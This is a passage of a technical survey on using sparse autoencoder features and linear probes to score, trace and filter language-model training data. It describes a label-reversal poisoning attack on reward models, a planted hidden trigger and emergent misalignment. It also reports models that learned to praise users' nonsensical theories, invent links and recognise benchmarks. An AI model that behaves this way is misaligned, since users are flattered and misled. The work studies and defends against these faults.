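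The comparison with untargeted synthetic data makes it less likely that the improvement came just from adding synthetic text. Results were very similar when a different language model wrote the examples. General abilities stayed about the same or improved slightly. On a test of school mathematics, for example, the score rose from 73.7 with natural data to 77.0.

Features can also help produce examples of what a model should avoid. Language models occasionally get stuck repeating the same text. This happens so rarely that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers over its worse ones, gives them little practice at avoiding it. The Qwen team found features that became more active during such loops. For each training prompt, they generated one extra answer with those features strengthened, so that it would probably repeat itself and earn a low reward. Repetition fell faster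 and further than in ordinary reinforcement learning at all three model sizes tested. An earlier attempt to generate better answers by strengthening features had failed because it didn't produce correct reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent.

### Scoring preference pairs

Much fine-tuning data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Some developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses to guide the language model's training. A mislabelled pair can teach the reward model to favour the worse response.

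Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the pairs that matter most for safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, starting from Llama 3.2 models with one billion and three billion parameters, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward models' activations. For each feature $i$, they added up its activity on all the preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and on all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and calculated

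$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average total activity of a feature, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A positive score means the feature is more active on preferred responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that scored 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time.

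Shi and colleagues scored each response by adding up the activity of the selected features with positive scores, subtracting the activity of those with negative scores, and dividing by the response's length. A pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A high pair score means the preferred response is much safer than the rejected one, at least as the features represent safety.

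They tested the scores in two ways, training new reward models each time. The first test was an attack that reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. With 5% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's safety score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat stayed high, at 91.3. Reversing the same number of labels at random left the safety score at 92.8. Reversing the pairs with the largest gap in the original reward model's scores lowered the safety score to 77.7, but also cut the chat score to 57.5. The pairs chosen using features were therefore important for safety and much less important for anything else.

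The second test cleaned the data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% worked best, but the gains were small: the safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. When Shi and colleagues varied the layer, the dictionary size and other settings for the smaller model, the attack worked under every setting, but the safety score after cleaning ranged from about 91.1 to 94.5. A poor choice of settings could therefore leave the model slightly less safe than before.

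A correctly labelled pair can still get a low score. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story. The preferred response gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses, so the label is right, but the pair gets a negative score. Removing many pairs like this could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals. They acknowledge that heavier filtering discards rare borderline cases that help the model generalise.

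The feature descriptions can also mislead. One feature described as "avoiding harmful or unsafe content" was more active on rejected responses, so the method counted its activity as evidence against a response. A developer who picked features by description alone would probably have counted it in the response's favor. Comparing preferred and rejected responses corrects for this, but only if most of the original labels are right.

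Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rank the pairs instead of using the features. Reversing the pairs in the top 5% of its ranking lowered the chat score to 76.8 but left the safety score at 91.9. This is surprising because the judge was supposed to rank pairs by safety, and the result may reflect how they set up the judge more than what judges can do. They worked only with small reward models and didn't use any of them to train a language model.

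### Tracing one harmful behaviour to its data

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published *Probe-Based Data Attribution* in April 2026. The paper deals with a fault that DPO accidentally introduced into OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

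Goodfire represented the fault as a direction in the model's activations. For 150 prompts of this kind, it took the harmful response from the model after DPO and the refusal from the model before DPO, ran both through the pre-DPO model, and averaged the differences between their activations. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, Goodfire then subtracted the rejected response's activations from the preferred response's, and ranked the pairs by how closely these differences aligned with the harmful direction.

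The highest-ranked pairs contained requests for explicit or insulting material, where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO training. On 120 separate prompts from real users, harmful responses fell by 63%, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics, instruction-following or needless refusal. Reversing the labels of those pairs instead of removing them cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered its mathematics scores.

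Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and the probe showed that some were responsible for far more of the problem than others. Removing the data from the four worst models was an even simpler change and worked best, cutting harmful responses by 84%. The scores were most useful here for finding a fault in how the dataset had been made, which Goodfire could then correct without judging each pair separately.

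When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a language-model judge or a method based on training gradients, but both alternatives did better when it removed the smallest number of pairs. Scoring the whole dataset took about $30 of computing time with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find suitable prompts, Goodfire started with 8,000 and generated 100 responses to each from both versions of the model, with and without a formatting instruction. A language model then had to score all 3.2 million responses. The probe also requires a model that has already learned the bad behaviour, so a developer can use it to repair a dataset only after a first training run.

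### From matching a concept to estimating an effect

A pair can resemble a behaviour without doing much to cause it. Influence functions address this by estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Developers normally apply them to a single test response, which tends to turn up training examples with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the test response with a concept, represented by a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in activation space. Apart from its sign, their score for a training example $z$ is

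$$I_{\mathbf{v}}(z) = \nabla_\theta f_{\mathbf{v}}(x)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $f_{\mathbf{v}}(x)$ is how far the activation on a test prompt $x$ points along $\mathbf{v}$, $L(z)$ is the training loss on the example $z$, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that adjusts for the curvature of the loss. The first gradient gives the parameter change that would most strengthen the concept, and the second gives the change that training on the example would produce. The score is large when these two changes point in similar directions.

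This takes a lot of computation, so Kowal and colleagues derived two cheaper versions by replacing $H$ and other large matrices with simple stand-ins. The first, called projection difference, compares the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$\mathbf{v}^\top \left[\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')\right]$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation for a prompt and response. Under the first version, an evil response in the training data gets a high score only if the model wasn't already inclined to write something similar. The second version, called the vector filter, keeps only the first term, $\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{a}(x, y)$, which is an ordinary probe score for how strongly the example expresses the concept. The derivation shows what a developer must assume to treat such a score as an estimate of what a model learns from an example.

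Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The filter was about 20 times faster than either influence method, and the real gap is larger because these times exclude calculating $H$.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Half of each dataset was good examples, and the other half was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by their effect on a direction for "evil", removed some of them and trained again.

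Removing the highest-ranked examples made the model substantially less evil, according to a language-model judge. Training only on the top 10% to 20% sometimes made it much more evil than training on everything. For example, training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected part gave a score about ten times higher. On all four datasets, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did.

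The versions that needed less compute worked well on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations may contain little for the filter to detect, even though training on many such sums can change how the model behaves elsewhere. This is direct evidence that an example's content can be a poor predictor of how training on it will affect the model.

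The gradient-based scores are estimates too. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions gave different estimates of which examples mattered, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets.

These experiments relied less on SAE features, using them mostly to group examples. For a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions picked out groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing groups chosen by Concept Influence also reduced the evil score more. In another small test, the team planted a hidden trigger in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They used features from an SAE variant as the target concepts and found most of the training examples responsible for the trigger, without relying on knowledge of what it was.

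Kowal and colleagues also tried the method on OASST1, an ordinary dataset of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter, which takes the least compute, did best here, perhaps because toxic conversations are easy to recognise from their content. However, it lowered the evil score by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The result also suggests that most of the dataset added little to the conversation score.

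### Predicting what preference training will change

All of these rankings start with a behaviour someone has already chosen. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Goodfire, June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried to find out, without choosing a behaviour in advance, what a preference dataset would teach a model. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs for the OLMo models.

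They first grouped SAE features that tend to fire together, because one feature often covers only a narrow part of a behaviour. They then grouped the preference pairs by subject, using the features active on either response. Within each subject, they looked for feature groups that fired more on preferred responses than on rejected ones:

$$\text{difference} = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

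For each pair, $u$ is the share of a group's features that fire only on the preferred response, minus the share that fire only on the rejected one. The formula compares the average $u$ for pairs within a subject with the average for all other pairs. Without that comparison, many features might seem to matter only because preferred responses tend to be longer. Bhalla and colleagues kept only the differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

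They also ran the analysis in the other direction, starting with a type of prompt and asking which features distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. This could show, for example, whether a dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing ordinary requests for advice.

To check the predictions, they trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes in feature groups accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions about particular types of prompt accounted for 58%. Each type often made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model much.

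The 90% figure is impressive but fairly limited in scope, because the predictions and outcomes use the same features and the test prompts came from Dolci itself. DPO directly rewards a model for moving towards the preferred responses, so some agreement was likely. A simpler method, such as counting words or having a language model summarise the differences, might also predict much of the change.

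More usefully, the feature groups revealed specific problems that standard tests could easily miss. Some pairs rewarded answers to harmful requests presented as fiction, and models trained on the data became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model also learned to give links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them made up, and to praise users for nonsensical theories about physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, adds that general sycophancy tests showed almost no change, so the physics problem would have been hard to find without looking at the data. Goodfire has a reason to emphasise such successes because it is building the method into a commercial product, but anyone can check the examples because Ai2, which makes OLMo, publishes the training pipeline.

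### When finding the data isn't enough

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether they could stop a model from learning the behaviours they found. They compared filtering with several methods that keep the data and change the training. In reward shaping, for instance, the developer subtracts a multiple of a feature or probe score from the reward, so responses that express the unwanted concept earn less. This puts the interpretability signal inside the training objective, a practice some researchers object to.

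Researchers began with traits they had planted in the training data. After they rewrote 5% of the data to bring up goblins, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to one set of prompts. Hiding the relevant tokens worked well for the goblin trait, which depends on a few specific words, but less well for traits such as formality and overconfidence, which are spread across a whole response.

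Formatting allowed a clearer comparison of labelling tools, because a simple text search can count bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time. Filtering with a linear probe tended to reduce all five, as if the probe detected decorative formatting in general. Filtering with SAE features affected the others less, but also removed less formatting overall. The researchers suggest that SAE features are narrower. For example, bold type may have separate features in web text and scientific documents, so a developer who selects only some of them will miss cases.

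The tests on harmful requests used models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can stop a model from learning to comply, but it can't make the model refuse more often than training on the remaining data would. A developer who wants more refusals than that has to add examples, reverse labels or change the reward.

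Behaviours tied to particular prompts were the hardest to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four of them: the praise for physics theories, the invented links, a strange genre of fan fiction, and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from. The best method they found for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

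Removing the relevant fan fiction pairs with text patterns did not stop the model from writing more fan fiction after DPO. The same kind of story was much more common in the data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning, where the model had probably learned to write it. Other preference pairs that rewarded similar writing could then reinforce this. Labelling only the preference data, however accurately, would have missed the larger source.

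## Do features label more accurately than simpler methods?

Usually they don't. Given the same labelled examples, a linear probe trained directly on a model's activations tends to label text at least as accurately as SAE features do. Features have been more accurate in some comparisons, but in the best documented one they used information from every token of a text, while the probe used only the last token.

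A developer without labelled examples has to choose features by their descriptions, so the accuracy of the labels depends on whether those descriptions are right.

### Do features mean what their descriptions say?

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, checked 200 randomly chosen features by hand. The features came from a public SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and their automatically written descriptions came from the website Neuronpedia. For 155 features, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern in common. Of the other 45, 22 had an inaccurate description and 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate one.

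With a sample of 200, the true share in this SAE could plausibly be between 8% and 17%. Other SAEs may do better. This one has about 262,000 features and reads layer 31 of the model's 62. Meng and colleagues later used a language model to filter out features with inconsistent activations or vague descriptions. The amounts of training data left after filtering imply that over 50,000 features passed at layer 16 of the same model, but fewer than about 26,000 at layer 31.

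Good descriptions were also more concentrated among the dictionary's earliest features. In this family of SAEs, those features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the later ones, which pushes them towards broad, common concepts. Meng and colleagues also trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction in activation space. Among features whose existing descriptions had passed the strictest filter, the new description agreed with the old one for 80.5% of early features but only 56.1% of features from the whole dictionary. A developer can probably trust the description of a broad feature, such as one for medicine, more than that of a narrow one.

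One reason descriptions go wrong is that a language model usually writes them from a few texts that strongly activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, classes this as weak evidence of what a feature means. A better test is whether the description predicts which unseen texts will activate the feature. The strongest tests include near misses, such as safety warnings for a feature supposed to detect threats, and check that the description doesn't fit other features equally well. Automatic interpretability scores can also mislead. In one experiment the survey cites, SAEs trained on randomly initialised models scored similarly to SAEs trained on real ones.

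A wrong description can lead a developer to choose a useless feature or overlook a useful one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian items in a test set with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature's description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a developer searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

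### Features that track something else

Choosing features by how much they differ between two labelled classes, as the Qwen team did for toxicity, doesn't rely on descriptions. But it picks up any difference between the classes, including ones the developer doesn't care about.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, ran into this problem when they looked for features of good reasoning. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations. They measured how well the features separated the two classes with the silhouette score, which for each solution is

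$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average distance to solutions in the same class and $b$ is the average distance to those in the other class. A score near 1 means the classes form separate clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

The average separation score was 0.005 with all the features. It rose to 0.79 when Nagilla and colleagues kept only the features that individually separated the classes and plotted the solutions on a two-dimensional map. Much of that rise was inevitable, because they measured separation on features they had chosen for separating the same data. An ordinary SAE for the same model, trained on general text, had no feature that passed the selection threshold.

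The high-reward solutions were also more often complete. Of these, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward solutions, and 100% properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 83%. A classifier that used only these two cues and the solution's length reached an AUC of 0.70. Without using the model's activations, a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rarer ones, reached 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions.

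Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect completeness. Completeness could explain much of the separation, but their evidence doesn't rule out other causes. The AUC of 0.70 varied a lot between test splits, and the text classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed words connected with answers and structure, so the classes must also have differed in other vocabulary. A more direct test would check whether the features still separate good from bad reasoning among complete solutions. Without that test, a developer who used the features to select good reasoning might mostly be selecting finished answers.

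Kantamneni and colleagues found a simpler case in a dataset of human and AI writing. One feature distinguished them with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe had learned the same cue, so the fault was in the dataset.

### Features against linear probes

Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. They ran Gemma 2 9B over each text and kept the activation at the last token. They then chose the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature. The competing methods used the raw activation and included a linear probe, also trained by logistic regression, and four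 other standard classifiers.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested what a developer would gain by adding feature classifiers to the standard ones. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data, first from the standard classifiers alone and then from both kinds together. Using validation data for this choice prevents lucky test results from making features look useful. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they picked a feature classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including feature classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

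The researchers had expected features to do better when good training data were scarce. A probe that learns 3,584 weights from a few examples can easily fit chance patterns in the data, whereas a probe that uses a short list of meaningful concepts is less able to. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and reversed up to half the labels at random. Features gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. Harmful documents in web text may be much rarer than positives were in even the 5% setting, at perhaps one in a thousand.

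Features also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it never fired on the French phrase. Newer kinds of SAE were not significantly better than older ones.

One experiment gave weak evidence that features have an advantage when human labels are wrong. It used CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text matched the language models more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels. This makes sense because a probe can learn the mistakes in its labels, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. But a classifier matches the language models on a disputed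 sentence whenever it disagrees with the original label, so a less accurate classifier can also score well there. Over the whole test set, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar result using artificial activations, whose labels are certain because the activations were generated from known concepts. Linear probes detected these concepts with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. But the probes were trained on well over a million correctly labelled activations, far more than a developer would normally have.

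Not everyone accepts that such tests measure the quality of an SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested features on probing tasks, because they expected a classifier built on a few good features to be less affected by accidental patterns and so to work better on unfamiliar text. In a discussion of their negative results, Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not give classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. If he is right, features could describe what a model represents well without beating probes on these tests, but that wouldn't help a developer who only needs accurate labels.

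### Why some studies favour features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more positive conclusion with models from the same Gemma 2 family. They added up each feature's activity over all the tokens in a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the full dictionary of features. In tests on toxic text in several languages, this gave F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the last token's activation and 0.75 to 0.80 for short lists of features. The features usually beat a TF-IDF classifier as well. However, averaged over many pairs of training and test languages, the short lists did better than the full dictionary, whose results varied more.

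The number of features explains part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128, and their results improved as the number rose. A dictionary of 16,000 to 131,000 features keeps far more information, but nobody can read that many weights to find out why the classifier flagged a text. The most accurate way to use features therefore loses much of their main advantage, which is that people can interpret them.

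The two methods also used different amounts of the text. Gallifant and colleagues collected features from every token, but their probe used only the last one. A single position can provide very little information. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined about 16,000 features at the last token of prompts for 1,600 summaries. For each grading criterion, only 132 to 152 of those features fired on any summary.

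Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation directly on 60 of their tasks. When features and probes both used only the last token, features won 2.2% of the time. When they took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, but still limited the competing methods to the last token, features won 19.6% of the time. They then gave the probes access to the whole text too, using an attention probe:

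$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The probe learns a direction $\mathbf{q}$ that determines each token's weight and a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that determines what the token contributes to the score. When this probe was included in the comparison, the features' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

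Whether a probe keeps track of token positions matters for filtering training data, where a few harmful words may sit inside a long document. *Speculative Probing* (2026) tested this by inserting personal information into half of a set of documents up to 2,048 tokens long, to imitate a company that wants to keep such information out of its training data. A probe that compressed each document into a single vector was right 72% of the time, while two methods that kept track of token positions were right every time. The inserted passages came from a different dataset, which probably made them easy to spot, but the single-vector probe still missed many of them.

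The table shows how the main comparisons were set up, including one by Das and Fioretto on privacy that also measured cost.

| Comparison | Features used | Tokens used by features | Tokens used by the probe | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | 16 or 128 | Last | Last | Probe |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, whole-text test | 128 | All | All | Probe in most tasks |
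| Gallifant and colleagues | Entire dictionary | All | Last | Features |
| Das and Fioretto | Entire dictionary, combined into one direction | Last | Last | Probe, slightly |

Tuning may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each competing method, and they argue that researchers should put as much effort into improving the baseline as the features. They also found no significant benefit from converting features to ones and zeros. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the stronger baseline can't explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also used different tasks, classifiers and ways of selecting features. Settling the disagreement would take an experiment that varied one choice at a time and kept the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same.

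### How few examples does a probe need?

Features would still be useful if probes needed many more labels. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe on one to ten positive examples. They used spam emails with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B.

The main finding was that a large supply of negative examples partly makes up for a shortage of positive ones. For the five best probes, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced set raised average AUC on spam by 0.045, and raised recall by 0.093 when the probes were set to flag 1% of ordinary emails. With 340 honest answers, the gains on dishonesty were 0.055 in AUC and 0.034 in recall. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUC gains almost disappeared and the recall gain on spam shrank to 0.015, but recall on dishonesty still rose by 0.041.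 Ordinary text is easy to collect, so this approach suits a developer looking for rare harmful material.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model write extra spam. Doubling the positive examples with it helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Making ten or twenty times as many usually lowered performance, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style, but probes built on SAE features kept improving.

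The tests were easier than real filtering in some respects. The researchers kept only the emails that the model already classified correctly when asked, and half of the test examples were positive. Flagging 1% of ordinary text would also be far too much on the web, where harmful documents are rare. The benefit of extra negatives didn't clearly carry over to spam in text messages, where AUC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031.

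Even so, the study weakens the case for using features to reduce the number of labeled examples a developer needs. Checking whether a feature works takes about ten examples of the target material, which is already enough to train a probe.

### Language-model judges and cost

Judges need no labelled examples, so they are most comparable to features chosen by description. Reading an existing model's activations can take much less compute than running a judge, especially when the model is processing the text anyway.

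*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tested how well a linear probe, an SAE and Llama Guard 4 (a language model trained to detect unsafe content) recognised requests for private information that an insurance assistant shouldn't reveal to the user asking. All three caught every attack made in a single message. Llama Guard also flagged 76% of harmless requests, even though the researchers had given it the privacy rules. The probe flagged none, and the SAE flagged very few. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.0054% for the SAE, but the SAE's overall accuracy of 99.58% with no missed attacks implies a rate nearer 0.8% if half of the requests were harmless.

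Training the SAE took about four million times as much computation as training the probe, although a developer with a suitable public SAE can skip this step. Once trained, each method added about 0.06 milliseconds per request, compared with 381 milliseconds for Llama Guard. The accuracy results are weak evidence about individual features because Das and Fioretto trained the SAE on simple children's stories and combined all its features into a single direction, so the method worked much like an ordinary probe.

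The commercial evidence is more favourable. According to Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, classifiers built on SAE features detected personal information for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, at between a tenth and a five-hundredth of the cost of language-model judges with similar accuracy. They also did better than other methods when trained on synthetic data and tested on real data. Reading a model's internal activity gave 96% accuracy, while asking the same model for a judgement gave 51%. This gap mostly shows that the model was a poor judge, since other judges matched the features' accuracy at a higher cost. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in favourable results, but Rakuten did put the classifiers into use.

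Other internal signals can provide the same saving without an SAE. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to find individual neurons related to safety, then combined neurons from several layers into a harm detector. The detector generalised better to new tests and ran more efficiently than language models trained as safety filters.

A developer can also have a strong judge label only a sample, then train a probe on those labels. Rathi and Radford tested something close to this with coarse labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and it worked almost as well as using labels from features. So even if features cost far less than judging a whole corpus, they may have little advantage over a probe trained on a judge's labels.

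### When features are worth using

The best argument for features is that they can reveal things the developer didn't know to look for, whereas a probe and a judge's prompt both need a target. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) represented each document by its active features, using a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used this to find how datasets differ and which properties tend to occur together, though they sometimes had to rewrite the feature descriptions first.

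Kantamneni and Engels, whose comparisons were mostly unfavourable to features, agree that this is the most promising use. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that they eventually found the same dataset faults with ordinary probes, but that features and existing tools such as Neuronpedia made the work much easier. Their method of using a probe to find faults might also miss an accidental cue if it was only the second or third strongest.

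Features can also label individual tokens when nobody has marked the relevant ones in advance. This advantage is smaller when a judge can label sentences, because a token classifier can learn from those labels.

A person can inspect and correct a short list of features. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to a task. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar text, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC caused by the switch to unfamiliar text, so removing irrelevant features didn't make the classifiers reliable. Because descriptions are often wrong, a reviewer also needs to read the texts that activate a feature, including weak activations and near misses.

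## What harmful material do the features miss?

Features tend to miss harmful material on rare subjects, material that the annotator model or its SAE represents badly, and material whose features the developer never selected. They also can't flag data that teaches harmful behaviour without containing anything harmful. In all these cases the chosen features flag nothing, so a pipeline that keeps every unflagged text trains the successor on the material.

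### What an abstention means

A coverage gap is harmful material on which none of the chosen features votes. Such gaps are easy to overlook because an abstention looks the same whether a text is harmless or the features simply can't detect the harm. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the texts is harmful, and the features flag a share $r$ of the harmful texts and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The chance that an unflagged text is harmful is then

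$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

In the earlier example of a million forum documents, 1,000 were harmful and the rule caught 800 of them. An unflagged document has a 0.02% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.1% for the forum as a whole, so the lack of a flag is, on average, some evidence that a document is safe.

The average can hide a subject that the features miss. Suppose 300 of the documents discuss a certain nerve agent, 150 of them explain how to make it, and no chosen feature responds to the subject. For these documents $r$ and $f$ are both zero, so the formula reduces to $\pi$, which is 50% here. The abstentions give no information about which of the 300 are dangerous, and the filter keeps them all.

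### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

An SAE tends to learn common concepts first. Templeton and colleagues tested this on the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. They checked whether each of their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for each name, and how often the name occurred in text like the training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was close to one divided by the number of alive features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million features were alive, and its threshold was about one occurrence in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often.

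If the pattern holds for rarer concepts, one that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, over 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. Such a concept would still occur about 10,000 times in a training corpus of ten trillion tokens, so it could matter. The annotator may also be able to describe it well even if the SAE has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They examined just the five strongest features for each name, so they may have overlooked some.

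Several general features can sometimes together identify a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, where features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify it. Similarly, features for organophosphates, laboratory procedures and poisoning might together identify instructions for making a nerve agent. But the developer has to think of that combination or learn it from labelled examples. A rule that removes text whenever any one of the three features fires would remove a lot of ordinary chemistry.

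Making the dictionary larger may also help less than the estimate suggests. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as dividing $N$ features among concepts. If each concept needs exactly one feature, the SAE covers the $N$ most common concepts. But some concepts vary continuously, like positions on a circle. In the paper's experiments, small SAEs trained on points from a circle could keep lowering their loss by using more features, each for a shorter arc. A larger SAE might therefore divide common concepts more finely instead of finding rare ones.

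In their model, the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n$ features is $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that the SAE finds grows as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, where only the most common concept could be divided this way, an SAE with 100 million features found just three million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they used artificial concepts that also varied in strength, the SAEs gained little from dividing them, so the problem may be minor in practice.

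### SAEs for a chosen domain

A developer can train an SAE on text from the domain of interest instead of enlarging the whole dictionary. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues started with an SAE trained on educational web pages. They froze it and trained a second SAE, with only 1,024 features, on the first one's reconstruction error, the part of each activation that the first SAE fails to rebuild. They did this separately for chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates, using a billion tokens for each.

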